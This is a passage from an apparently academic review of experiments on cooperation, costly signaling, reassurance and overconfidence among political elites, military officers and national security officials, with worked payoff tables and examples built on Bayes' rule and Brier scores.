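Punishment, by contrast, became hostile. Officers now punished members of other platoons, including those who had cooperated, more than members of their own. This could not help their platoon win, because the researchers calculated the prize before deducting any punishment. Punishment also depended much less than before on what a player had done. Punishing cooperators and defectors alike gives nobody a reason to cooperate, so rivals may be poor enforcers of an agreement even when they are willing to pay to enforce it.

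These young reserve officers had known their platoons for three weeks and had no responsibility for policy, but the army formed the groups at random, so differences in background cannot explain the results. Longer-standing loyalties may have stronger effects. Goette, Huffman and Meier, in *The Impact of Social Ties on Group Interactions*, found that favoritism was stronger in real groups than in groups that existed only as labels in the laboratory.

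### Climate negotiators and unequal outcomes

People who dislike unequal outcomes can sustain cooperation that selfish players cannot. In the 2007 working paper *Do Equity Preferences Matter in Climate Negotiations?*, Dannenberg, Sturm and Vogt measured this dislike among people involved in international climate policy. They invited 1,480 people, and 116 (about 8 percent) responded. About three quarters of the respondents worked for national governments, and 82 had attended a UN climate conference or one of its preparatory meetings.

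The researchers used a model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. For two people, it gives a person's satisfaction as

own payoff − α × (amount by which the other is ahead) − β × (amount by which the person is ahead).

A selfish person has α and β of zero. To measure β, the researchers had participants make a series of choices between getting $200 while the other person got nothing and both getting an equal amount, which rose in steps from $0 to $210. Someone who is indifferent between the two options when the equal amount is x has β = 1 − x/200. To measure α, the researchers offered $40 each or an uneven split of $200 that gave the other person more. They drew ten participants at random and paid them according to one of their choices. The expected payment was about $9 a person.

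| | Climate policy participants | Students in a similar study |
|---|---|---|
| Average α (dislike of being behind) | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Average β (dislike of being ahead) | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Equal payment as good as $200 for oneself and nothing for the other, at the average β | $82 each | $129 each |

The climate participants appear willing to give up much more for equality. But over 60 percent of the students had studied economics or business, compared with 8 percent of the climate group, and most had been in experiments before. The money also meant less to the climate participants. The measure of β has another problem. Once the equal payments exceed $100 each, they total more than $200, so a person who wanted only the largest total would switch at about that point and appear to have a β of about 0.5. One of the two most common ranges of β in the climate group was 0.5 to 0.6.

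More than 60 percent of the climate participants who gave consistent answers to both sets of questions did not mind being behind. They had an α of zero, meaning that they took any uneven split that paid them more than $40. The elites in the ultimatum game, by contrast, demanded an average of $31 out of $100. If dislike of being behind were the only reason for that demand, it would imply an α of 31/(69 − 31), or about 0.8. The samples differ, but so do the situations. In an ultimatum game another person chooses the low offer, whereas here the experimenters set the split. Officials may therefore object more to being treated badly than to ending up with less.

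The model also predicts when players with such preferences would contribute to a public good. Suppose each dollar contributed returns an amount a to the contributor, and everyone else contributes. A player who withholds a dollar gains 1 − a in money but ends up a dollar ahead of the others, which lowers the player's utility by β. The player contributes if a + β is greater than 1. At the average β of 0.59, a must exceed 0.41.

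Free riders make this harder, because contributors fall behind them. Fehr and Schmidt showed that cooperation among the rest can survive only if the free riders' share of the other players is below

(a + β − 1) / (α + β).

With the climate group's averages, this limit is about 9 percent when the return is 50 cents on the dollar and about 41 percent when it is 80 cents. A dislike of inequality therefore makes cooperation possible but not robust, and cooperation depends heavily on the perceived return from contributing. Dannenberg and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the United States, whose government under George W. Bush saw little benefit in cutting emissions, left the Kyoto Protocol while Europe stayed.

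Negotiators also represent governments, which may care less about equality than the negotiators do. The survey asked participants how a group of delegates from their country would choose. Among participants with above-average α, 47 percent expected the delegates to claim more than they themselves had, 29 percent expected the same choice, and none expected the delegates to claim less. The published article, *Do Equity Preferences Matter for Climate Negotiators?* (2010), reports no significant differences between world regions and concludes that countries' positions on climate change depend more on national interests than on different views of fairness.

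Negotiators may believe their own fairness arguments. Lange, Löschel and Vogt asked people involved in climate policy why regions appeal to equity. Respondents were more likely to give a favorable reason when the region was their own or supported the rule they personally preferred.

### Choosing between treaties

Officials can also choose which game to play by joining an agreement, staying out or asking for a different one. In *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation*, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues (2014) asked 92 US policy elites and 509 university students about the design and ratification of trade agreements, and measured their patience and strategic reasoning in separate tasks.

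Students who were more patient or better at anticipating others' moves tended to prefer agreements with more members and larger long-term benefits. Adding an enforcement mechanism made students more willing to ratify, but strategic skill had about twice as large an effect. The elites showed similar patterns. The experiment did not assign strategic skill, so its link with ratification might partly reflect education or knowledge of trade.

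More surprisingly, the best strategists were particularly willing to ratify. If looking further ahead mainly made people expect defection, they should have been the most reluctant. Perhaps they could see how enforcement and future dealings would make others comply. The temptation to defect may also be weaker in a trade agreement than in a prisoner's dilemma, since many economists think a country gains from lowering its own tariffs whatever others do.

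A government may also doubt its own ability to comply. Some scholars think leaders sign agreements they expect their country to break because they hope to benefit by defecting while others cooperate. *No False Promises* (Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor, 2017) examines this claim in an experiment with policy elites and, as its title suggests, argues against it.

If officials do avoid promises they expect their own side to break, agreements will tend to fail differently from how the equilibrium prediction describes. Governments that doubt they would comply will stay out or ask for weaker terms, and those that join will mostly comply. A good compliance record would then partly reflect who joined, and would be little evidence of how well the agreement could restrain a government that wanted to cheat.

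### Conflicting results and missing negotiators

The studies differ on how much circumstances change officials' behavior. American legislators hardly reacted to discussion or to the prospect of further rounds, whereas a small prize greatly changed how Swiss officers punished one another, and an enforcement clause made policy elites more willing to ratify a treaty. Age may be one reason, since the legislators were 53 on average and may have had firmer habits than officers in their first years of service. Sample size is an equally good explanation, because an experiment with 37 people can detect only large effects.

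The studies agree more on reciprocity. Zambian officeholders, members of Congress and Swiss officers all seem to respond to how others have treated them or how they expect to be treated. For people who reciprocate, an agreement is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, and enforcement can help by making cooperation less risky. But the elites who favored enforcement were judging a rule on paper, while the officers had to apply one themselves and did so unfairly once their groups were competing.

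Very few of these participants have taken part in international negotiations. State legislators and platoon officers don't do so as part of their work, and the Zambian study selected its subjects from close elections. The group of 92 American policy elites may include some negotiators. Only the climate study clearly recruited from international talks, and some of the 82 participants who had attended them did so as observers. Of those 82, 34 gave consistent answers to both sets of questions. In these questions, participants alone decided how to divide money, with no opponent to trust or mistrust, so none of these experiments has had negotiators from different countries play a cooperation game against one another.

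## How leaders and officials judge signals of resolve and reassurance

In most of the games described so far, each player knew what the other stood to gain. Governments rarely know this about each other. A state that would go to war over a border region has good reason to say so, but a state that would give way has the same reason to claim it would fight, so a rival learns little from the statement alone. States therefore use costly signals, which are acts that convey intentions because a sender with different intentions would lose too much by taking them.

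A state may want to show resolve, its willingness to stand firm in a dispute despite the losses it may suffer. It may also want to reassure another state that it does not intend to exploit that state's restraint. Arms control depends heavily on reassurance, but the experiments on legislators and officials mostly concern resolve.

### Sinking costs and tying hands

In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways to make a signal costly. Almost all later research on costly signals in international relations starts from them, according to *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020). A state sinks costs when it pays for the signal immediately and cannot recover the money whatever happens next. The usual example is mobilizing troops. A state ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it backs down. A leader who threatens war in public does this if voters would punish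 a retreat, but the leader suffers no penalty if the rival never tests the threat.

An example shows when each method works. Suppose a state claims a disputed territory, and its rival does not know whether the state is resolved or bluffing. A resolved state values the territory at 20 and a bluffer values it at 4. Either would win a war half the time, and fighting reduces its payoff by 8. War is worth 0.5 × 20 − 8 = 2 to the resolved state and 0.5 × 4 − 8 = −6 to the bluffer. Backing down is worth 0 to both. The rival gives way only if it expects the state to fight.

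| Situation | Payoff to a resolved state | Payoff to a bluffer |
|---|---|---|
| No signal, rival presses its claim | 2 (fights) | 0 (backs down) |
| Sunk cost of 3, rival gives way | 17 | 1 |
| Sunk cost of 10, rival gives way | 10 | −6 |
| Penalty of 5 for backing down, rival gives way | 20 | 4 |
| Penalty of 5 for backing down, rival presses its claim | 2 (fights) | −5 (backs down) |

If the signal persuades the rival, the resolved state gains 18, because it gets 20 instead of 2. The bluffer gains only 4. Only the resolved state would pay a sunk cost between 4 and 18, so paying it distinguishes the two. Bluffers would also pay a cost of 3, so the rival could learn nothing from it.

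This works because the resolved state values the territory more than the bluffer does. Suppose the bluffer also valued it at 20, and avoided war only because its losses from fighting would be 12 rather than 8. The bluffer would then gain 20 from a successful bluff, more than the resolved state's 18, so it would accept any sunk cost that the resolved state would accept.

A resolved state loses nothing by tying its hands, because it would fight anyway and so never incurs the penalty for backing down. A bluffer incurs the penalty only if the rival presses on despite the signal. If the chance of that is q, a bluffer who gains 4 when the rival backs down and faces a penalty of 5 otherwise expects 4(1 − q) − 5q = 4 − 9q, which is negative once q exceeds 4/9, or about 44 percent. If rivals nearly always gave way to public threats, bluffers could make such threats safely, and rivals would soon have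 reason to stop believing them.

If the penalty is above 6, a bluffer who is challenged would rather fight, for a payoff of −6, than retreat, so the signal changes what the state will do. Its rival then has good reason to believe a state that has tied its hands in this way. But if the rival misreads the signal and presses on, the two sides go to war over something the bluffer hardly wanted.

Real signals usually combine the two methods. Mobilization sinks costs, and Branislav Slantchev showed that it also ties hands by improving the state's chances in a war. If mobilizing raised the chance of victory in the example from 50 to 70 percent, war would be worth 6 to the resolved state instead of 2. Retreating is also embarrassing if the public can see the mobilization.

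### Costs paid later and costs that can be recovered

Quek noticed that Fearon's two methods differ in two ways. The sender bears sunk costs immediately, whatever it does next, but bears tied-hands costs later, depending on what it does next. The possible combinations of these two properties give four mechanisms.

| | Sender bears the cost whatever it does | Cost depends on whether the sender follows through |
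|---|---|---|
| **Paid now** | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| **Paid later** | Installment costs | Tied-hands costs |

Installment costs are fixed costs that the sender will pay in the future. Quek's main example is an American nuclear base on an ally's territory. Construction is a sunk cost, but the United States must also pay for guards and specialized staff for years afterward. Using US government figures, Quek estimates the cost of building nuclear storage at existing European airbases at $384 million in total, and the upkeep of one base with 20 warheads at about $260 million a year. The host country and its enemies may also count the risk of an accident among the burdens the United States has accepted.

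A promise to keep paying can be less convincing than money already spent, because the sender may stop. If closing a base would cost more than running it, the commitment is firm. Otherwise, the payments are persuasive only to the extent that observers expect them to continue, and the sender may also need to tie its hands, for example through a treaty. Announcing plans to build a base is an even weaker signal, because the government has not yet spent anything.

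Reducible costs are costs that the sender incurs immediately but can offset later by doing what it said it would do. They work like a deposit that the sender loses if it doesn't follow through.

Quek tested the four mechanisms (sunk, tied-hands, installment and reducible costs) in experiments with ordinary participants. High costs improved credibility in every case, but a low-cost signal was more credible than a free one only when the cost was reducible.

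Theory roughly predicts the jump between low and high costs, since in the example above the rival learns nothing from a sunk cost until it exceeds 4. The result for reducible costs is harder to explain. These costs give the sender a reason to follow through, but so do tied hands, and a low penalty for backing down did not persuade anyone. Perhaps people are more convinced when the sender has already handed over something it wants back.

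### How Israeli legislators read signals

In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) tested critics' doubts about whether real leaders respond to sunk-cost or hand-tying signals at all. They ran a survey experiment on members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, and a parallel one on the public, varying the signals a state sent and asking participants to judge how resolved it was. Both kinds of signal affected the judgments of legislators and of the public.

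The legislators disagreed about how much the signals meant. Signaling models generally treat all observers as alike, so that everyone who sees the same act draws the same conclusion from it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows where observers can part ways:

odds of resolve after the signal = odds before × (chance that a resolved state sends it / chance that a bluffer sends it).

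Two legislators can see the same troops mobilize and reach different conclusions about a state's resolve without any error of logic, because they hold different theories of how states behave. For example, both might start at even odds that the state is resolved and agree that 80 percent of resolved states would mobilize in the dispute. If one thinks 20 percent of bluffers would also mobilize, the likelihood ratio is 4, and she ends up 80 percent confident that the state is resolved. If the other thinks half of bluffers would, the ratio is 1.6, and he ends up about 62 percent confident.

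How credible Knesset members found the signals depended on their foreign policy dispositions, meaning their general attitudes to matters such as the use of force. Their military and political experience did not explain the differences, whereas in the ultimatum game the elites with the longest careers made the highest demands. The Knesset study could easily have missed a modest effect of experience, because the Knesset has only 120 seats and any sample of its members will be small. The evidence that dispositions matter is stronger. If they do, a show of force that impressed one government may not impress its successor, even if the new ministers have served just as long.

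Observers also weigh signals alongside everything else they know about a state. Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2021) used a conjoint experiment in *How do Observers Assess Resolve?* to find out which facts people rely on. In a conjoint experiment, participants judge descriptions made up of many features, each drawn at random. A country might be strong, democratic and known for backing down in one description, and weak, autocratic and known for standing firm in the next. Because the features vary independently, the researchers can estimate the effect of each one separately. This is almost impossible with historical cases, where strong states also tend to have more at stake and more past disputes.

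The roughly 2,000 Americans who took part relied heavily on a country's military capabilities, its stakes in the dispute, its signals and its past actions. Kertzer and his co-authors call them intuitive deterrence theorists because scholars of deterrence emphasize the same four things. Those scholars have long disputed whether backing down once makes a state look weak the next time, and in this experiment it did.

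The participants also thought democracies were less resolved than autocracies. Many scholars had expected the opposite, reasoning that elected leaders would face a larger penalty for retreating from a public threat and should therefore be easier to believe. Observers don't seem to reason this way, perhaps because they see voters as a reason for a leader to avoid war.

In a replication, members of the Knesset interpreted costly signals much as the American public had, and they too saw democracies as less resolved. A later study by the same three researchers, *Democratic Reputations in Crises and War* (2023), compared Knesset members with six national samples from four democracies. Respondents thought considerably better of democracies in war than in crises. If rivals share this view, a democracy may have to send costlier signals than an autocracy to make the same threat believable, even though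 its enemies would expect it to fight well. All the respondents lived in democracies, however, so officials in an autocracy may judge differently.

These experiments show what people take as evidence of resolve. The next section discusses whether their judgments are accurate.

### Reputation for diplomats, capabilities for officers

A government has to judge how credible others are and decide how much its own credibility is worth. *Credibility, Organizational Politics, and Crisis Decision Making* (2024) reports an experiment in which more than 250 US national security officials read about a crisis and gave advice. The study also draws on historical surveys of American elites.

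When judging credibility, diplomats tended to look at the country's reputation, and based their advice on the use of force on how much that reputation was at stake. Military officials looked at whether the country had the forces to carry out its threat. The two groups could therefore disagree about a crisis even when they agreed on the facts. If an ally is watching but few troops are nearby, a diplomat has a reason to recommend standing firm and an officer has a reason to advise against it. Their positions might be reversed if plenty of troops were nearby and nobody was watching.

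The researcher could randomly assign the details of the crisis but not the officials' careers, so the experiment cannot show whether people who care about reputation choose diplomacy or years in an embassy teach them to care about it. The difference hardly matters for predicting the advice a president will hear.

The officials were considering their own country's choices, so the results do not show how they would read a rival's signals. Perhaps a troop movement would impress officers and a public pledge would impress diplomats. If so, a signal that both sinks costs and ties hands would have a better chance of persuading a whole government.

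Advisers' views appear to influence what leaders do. In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2024), Tyler Jost, Kertzer and two colleagues studied records of 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They estimated how hawkish each of 1,134 decision makers was, and found that presidents were more likely to choose conflict when hawks dominated the discussion, even after accounting for the president's own views. The data are observational, so presidents already leaning toward force may have invited more hawks. In experiments on the American public, Jost and Kertzer also found that people defer heavily to advisers with military credentials, even on non-military questions.

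The time leaders have to think may also affect how they judge signals. *Shooting from the Hip*, by Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Kertzer, combines an experiment that put people under time pressure, a survey of thinking styles, an analysis of texts by American Cold War policymakers and a case study of Ronald Reagan. Intuitive thinking was associated with retaliation and a belief in standing firm, and careful analysis with diplomacy and cooperation. Only the experiment varied how people thought, but the texts suggest that the pattern extends to officials. A government that wants to reassure a rival through restraint may therefore do better to show restraint when the rival has time to think.

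### Why reassurance costs more than a threat

Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that it is harder for a state to look peaceful than to look tough. In coercive bargaining, where states threaten each other over something both want, a resolved state can often find a signal that does it no harm. The penalty for backing down in the earlier example was such a signal, because the resolved state never expected to incur it. Reassurance signals usually hurt even an honest sender. A peaceful state that dismantles its missiles has fewer to defend itself with if its neighbor turns out to be hostile.

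Many peaceful states will therefore refuse to disarm, which makes deception easier. If only hostile states kept their missiles, keeping them would reveal that a state was hostile. When frightened peaceful states keep theirs too, a hostile state can keep its missiles and claim to be frightened.

Yoder identifies another obstacle to reassurance, which arises when power is shifting. A rising state may cooperate only because it is still too weak to do otherwise, so its cooperation is poor evidence of how it will act once it is strong. Its threats are easier to believe, because it will be more willing to fight as it gains strength.

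The other obstacle is that the receiver may not know which issue prompted an act. A state wants its concessions to look like evidence of its attitude on the issues the receiver cares about most, and its military buildups to look like responses to minor local quarrels. The receiver knows this and discounts both. In bargaining, by contrast, a state has reason to be honest about its priorities, because it wants concessions on the issues that matter most to it.

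According to Yoder, states have reason to reassure each other only when the receiver is unsure of the sender's goals, the goals are not too far apart, and the receiver can protect itself in ways that hurt the sender. A very ambitious state will prefer to press its demands immediately. Threats and reassurance can go together. As the strategist Thomas Schelling pointed out, a threat to punish works only if the target believes that complying will spare it. A government may also make threats on one issue and offer reassurance on another. Yoder's example is China, which bargains with the United States over Taiwan while Washington remains unsure whether China will uphold or challenge the rules of the world economy.

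### Building trust in small steps

Despite these obstacles, Andrew Kydd argued in an influential model that two peaceful states can always find a way to reassure each other. The model combines the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. A benign player prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting the other, as in a stag hunt. A hostile player prefers exploitation, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Players know their own type but not the other's. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrate it with these payoffs:

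| Outcome | Benign player | Hostile player |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| Player defects, other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| Player cooperates, other defects | −1 | −1 |

The game has two rounds. The first-round payoffs are multiplied by α, so a small α means low initial stakes. Trust (t) is the probability that the other player is benign. In a single round, a benign player cooperates only if t is above one half. The interesting case is when trust is lower and players have to reassure each other by cooperating in the first round.

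Suppose both sides treat first-round cooperation as proof of a benign type and defection as proof of a hostile one. A benign player who cooperates earns 2α now and 2 later if the other is benign, and loses α if the other is hostile. Defecting earns α from a benign player and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is better if

t(2α + 2) − (1 − t)α ≥ tα, which gives α ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t).

A hostile player can defect at once and earn 2α from a benign partner. Or it can pretend to be benign, earning α now and 2 later, when it betrays the partner's trust. But if the other player is hostile too, pretending loses α. Defecting at once is better if

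2αt ≥ t(α + 2) − (1 − t)α, which gives α ≥ 2t.

Cooperation therefore separates the types when α lies between 2t and 2t / (1 − 2t). If trust is 25 percent, the stakes of the first round must be between 50 and 100 percent of the stakes of the second.

| First-round stakes, with 25% trust | Benign player: cooperate or defect | Hostile player: cooperate or defect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.25 | 0.44 or 0.06 | 0.38 or 0.13 | Hostile players cooperate too, so cooperation proves nothing |
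| α = 0.75 | 0.31 or 0.19 | 0.13 or 0.38 | Only benign players cooperate |
| α = 1.5 | 0.13 or 0.38 | −0.25 or 0.75 | Benign players are too afraid to cooperate |

Some level of stakes is suitable whenever trust is above zero, however low it is. This contradicts offensive realism, the view in international relations that states can almost never be confident of each other's intentions and must assume the worst. But the suitable range shrinks quickly as trust falls. With trust at 10 percent, it runs only from 0.20 to 0.25, so two governments that disagree slightly about how much is at stake could easily miss it.

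Shifting power can leave almost no first step that is both convincing and safe. Suppose a hostile state is growing stronger, so that betraying a trusting partner in the second round will earn it 4 instead of 2. It will now pretend to be benign unless α is at least 4t, which is 1 when trust (t) is 25 percent. That is also the most a benign player will risk.

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model with subjects in an economics laboratory. As the model predicts, benign players were best able to recognize each other and cooperate when the initial stakes were intermediate, but the effect was much smaller than predicted. Even after the most credible signals, players remained quite unsure about each other, and pairs of benign players often ended up competing. Low initial trust also reduced cooperation substantially, whereas Kydd's model predicts only a smaller first step.

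Yoder and Haynes see some support here for the pessimists, since people may discount signals that a rational observer would believe. But some benign players may have defected because they expected others to, without misreading any signal. Defection by everyone in both rounds is also an equilibrium of this game at every level of trust, although Kydd set that equilibrium aside as unrealistic. The players also could not talk to each other, and communication raises cooperation considerably in other laboratory dilemmas. Diplomats can talk, so they may do better than these subjects at finding the cooperative equilibrium.

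### When the receiver sees something else

A signal is objectively credible if benign states are more likely to send it than hostile ones. Yoder and Haynes point out that receivers may still not believe it. The sender knows what it gave up in making a concession and why, but the receiver has to guess both. Quek's results suggest that a government may expect some credit for a small but real sacrifice, while observers treat it as no sacrifice at all. Quek also remarks that policymakers rarely mention the logic of sinking costs when they send costly signals, so they may not be choosing those signals with the receiver's reasoning in mind.

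*The Price of Peace* (2020), by Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun, uses the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran to study how people respond to an adversary's concessions. In two survey experiments on the American public, costly signals increased trust mainly among people who had needed reassurance least. Those most suspicious of Iran changed their minds less, so the signals widened the divide in opinion.

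Bayes' rule shows how a concession can widen disagreement about an adversary's sincerity. Suppose one person starts out 60 percent sure that the adversary is sincere and another starts at 30 percent. The first thinks a sincere government is three times as likely as an insincere one to make the concession, and ends up about 82 percent sure. The second suspects a trick, thinks a sincere government is only 1.1 times as likely to make it, and ends up about 32 percent sure. The gap between them grows from 30 points to 50. A concession may thus reassure a rival's doves without persuading the hawks whose consent an agreement also needs.

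Asking people to see things from the other side, a common remedy for such suspicion, can backfire. Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Quek surveyed the Chinese and American publics for *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024). Both publics, and the Chinese in particular, showed the thinking that produces a security dilemma, in which each side arms for its own defense without realizing how threatening it looks to the other. Taking the other side's perspective often shifted the policies people favored towards escalation. Someone who imagines how the rival sees the dispute may conclude that the rival is frightened, or determined to win.

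Group discussion may make beliefs harder to change. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Carly Wayne, Kertzer and two colleagues compared how groups and individuals judged an adversary's resolve. Groups initially judged the adversary more resolved than individuals did, and they changed their view less when new information arrived. The experiment concerned resolve, but groups may be equally slow to revise their views of an adversary's intentions. If so, a state that has made a hostile first impression on a cabinet will need several concessions to undo it, and each time it will risk getting no response.

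## Overconfidence and escalation among officials

Officials who read a rival's signals also have to decide how sure to be of their reading. A government that is 90 percent sure its rival is bluffing will take risks it would avoid if it were only 60 percent sure. Researchers judge such estimates by their calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the statements prove true. Researchers can't judge calibration from one estimate, because something with a 70 percent chance of happening fails to happen three times in ten. But if a person gives each of a hundred statements a 70 percent chance, about 70 should be true. The person is overconfident if only 50 are true and underconfident if 90 are.

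### What 1,894 officials thought they knew

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) draws on 63,130 judgments by 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were attending the US National War College, the NATO Defense College, the Canadian Forces College or the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School. Officers normally study at such colleges around the time they become colonels, alongside civilians from foreign ministries and intelligence agencies. About 73 percent were active-duty military, and 59 percent were US citizens. In most classes more than 90 percent of students took part, so refusals, a common problem in studies of elites, are unlikely to explain the results.

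Each official estimated, for 30 to 40 statements, the chance that each was true. Most were about current facts, which Friedman could check immediately, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. A few were forecasts, such as that Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

When officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance, it was true 57 percent of the time. Even when they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. All nineteen classes were overconfident, and civilians did no better than officers. Forecasts were, if anything, worse than judgments about facts, although the forecasting questions may have been harder.

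Friedman could compare the officials with two groups of non-officials. The first was 775 online workers who, in 2015, took the same survey that a National War College class took. The second was volunteers from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited thousands of people to forecast world events. These volunteers answered different questions from the officials.

| Stated chance | True, officials | True, online workers | True, Good Judgment volunteers |
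|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

The officials were about as overconfident as the online workers and much more so than the volunteers. In Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials*, Friedman reports that similar surveys of undergraduates, master's students and financial professionals gave similar results. A career in national security does not seem to make people better at judging how much they know.

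### How certainty cancels knowledge

Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false). Lower scores are better. A person who gives a true statement a 75 percent chance scores (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625. Answering 50 percent to everything always scores 0.25, and picking probabilities at random would have averaged 0.335 on this survey.

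The officials averaged 0.280. About 68 percent of them scored worse than 0.25, so they would have done better to answer 50 percent every time. Yet they did know something, since the statements they thought more likely were in fact true more often. The Brier score can be split into two parts to show where this knowledge went. If a person gives the probability s to statements that are true with frequency f, the average score is

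f(1 − f) + (s − f)².

The first part of the score depends on how well the person sorts true statements from false ones, and the second penalizes poor calibration. For the statements that officials gave a 90 percent chance, the first part is 0.57 × 0.43 = 0.245, slightly better than the 0.25 for complete ignorance. The second is (0.90 − 0.57)² = 0.109, for a total of 0.354, which is worse than random guessing. Friedman calculates that 96 percent of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain about every statement.

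The difficulty of the questions affects these figures. People who are nearly always right have little room to be overconfident, whereas a survey full of surprising facts will make almost anyone look overconfident. Friedman found the same pattern in virtually every subset of the questions, so a few trick questions cannot explain it. But the survey as a whole may have been harder than the judgments officials make in their own fields.

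### A bias towards "yes"

The officials were more overconfident when they thought a statement was true than when they thought it was false. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true 57 percent of the time, a gap of 33 points. Those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time, a gap of 22 points. Friedman calls this a bias towards false positives, a tendency to believe false statements.

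The wording of the survey could have produced this pattern by chance, so he ran an experiment to check. For one question, half of the officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average estimates should add up to about 100 percent. Across 280 such questions, the totals averaged 110 percent, and 244 of them exceeded 100. Inflating each estimate by about 5 points would roughly account for the difference between the 33-point and 22-point gaps. Correcting for this still leaves a gap of more than 25 points on each side, so most of the officials' error was overconfidence.

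The same bias appeared when officials used words instead of numbers. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 percent of the time, while those they gave a "remote chance" were true only 12 percent of the time.

Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false, or that they tend to agree with whatever they are asked about. Either tendency would make their judgment depend on which question they are asked. In 2002, American analysts asked whether the aluminum tubes Iraq was importing were for nuclear centrifuges and concluded that they were, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. Friedman recommends that analysts divide the probability among several explanations rather than judge one alone. An official who asks only whether a treaty partner is cheating, or only whether it is complying, may overestimate the probability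 of that one possibility.

### Two minutes of training

Friedman also tested whether a warning would help. Before the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials spent an average of two minutes reading about the mistakes of earlier classes. They saw a graph of those classes' calibration and learned that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain. Another 643 officials took the survey without this warning.

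The trained officials had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. The improvement was a quarter of a standard deviation and is very unlikely to be due to chance. Training made the officials more cautious, moving their answers from an average of 28 points away from 50 percent to 23, and this accounted for about 91 percent of the improvement. There was little sign that they got better at telling true statements from false ones.

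Their average score was still worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50 percent every time. The officials took the survey right after reading the warning, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect would last until they were back at work. Longer training, such as an hour online in the Good Judgment Project, has also improved forecasts.

### Intelligence forecasts that were too cautious

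Studies of real intelligence reports have found different results. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) evaluates 1,514 forecasts from Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat. *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Yirka, 2014) reports that the forecasts came from two teams covering the Middle East and Africa. Calibration was very good, and so was discrimination, the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones.

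The analysts' small calibration errors came mainly from underconfidence. They were more underconfident about harder forecasts, as Mandel and Barnes report in Policy Options, and about those that mattered more for policy. An agency that keeps records can easily correct this kind of error. If events that analysts call 80 percent likely happen 90 percent of the time, the agency can read 80 as 90.

In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, the two researchers collected 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 used words such as "likely" that they could translate into numbers. These forecasts were again well calibrated and somewhat underconfident.

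Evidence from the United States is more mixed. Friedman describes a study by Nicholas Miller of 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates. The judgments were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner examined 99 forecasts by US analysts and found overconfidence on some subjects, underconfidence on others and poor calibration overall.

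Several differences could explain why Canadian analysts were too cautious and officials at war colleges were too certain. The analysts were specialists writing about their own regions, with time to look things up, while the officials answered dozens of questions on many subjects from memory. The analysts also knew that others would hold them to their forecasts, and Tetlock and Mellers (2014) point out in *Judging political judgment* that such accountability tends to improve judgment. They also note that 96 percent of the Canadian forecasts looked less than a year ahead. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts had done badly mostly on forecasts of five years or more, for which they did not feel accountable.

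The analysts may also have done well because their questions were easier. Tetlock and Mellers note that more than half of the Canadian forecasts had a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, which means the analysts were almost certain and right. Mandel and Barnes respond in their follow-up that the forecasts the analysts' agency had marked as key judgments were just as accurate, and they found no support for the idea that easy topics explained the good results. But nobody can reliably measure how hard a forecast was. A prediction that two navies won't clash this year may look easy afterwards even if the navies came within minutes of fighting.

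The right training depends on whether analysts are overconfident or underconfident. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* warns that telling all analysts to beware of overconfidence may make cautious ones vaguer. Friedman advises officials to treat likely outcomes as closer to 60 percent than 90 percent, especially if they have never had feedback on their estimates. Suppose an analyst's 90 percent forecasts come true 95 percent of the time. If the analyst followed Friedman's advice and said 60 percent instead, their average Brier score, by the formula above, would worsen from 0.05 to 0.17.

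In a negotiation, a government may have a careful written assessment of whether the other side will comply, yet its leaders may rely on their own impressions, particularly when time is short. Before the invasion of Iraq, senior members of the Bush administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks and assumed that the army could easily stabilize the country. Discussion among leaders may not correct such errors, because groups often share the biases of their members.

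### When both sides expect to win

War is costly, so two rational states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Historians and political scientists have long proposed that states fight anyway because they are overconfident about their chances (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman 2011, *Fortune Favours the Bold*). The same reasoning applies to any costly contest that the two sides could replace with an agreement.

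Suppose A and B are competing for a prize worth 1. A believes it will win with probability pA, and the contest would cost it cA, measured as a share of the prize. A therefore expects pA − cA from the contest and will refuse any smaller share. B will refuse anything below pB − cB. They can divide the prize to both sides' satisfaction only if these two minimum shares add up to no more than the whole:

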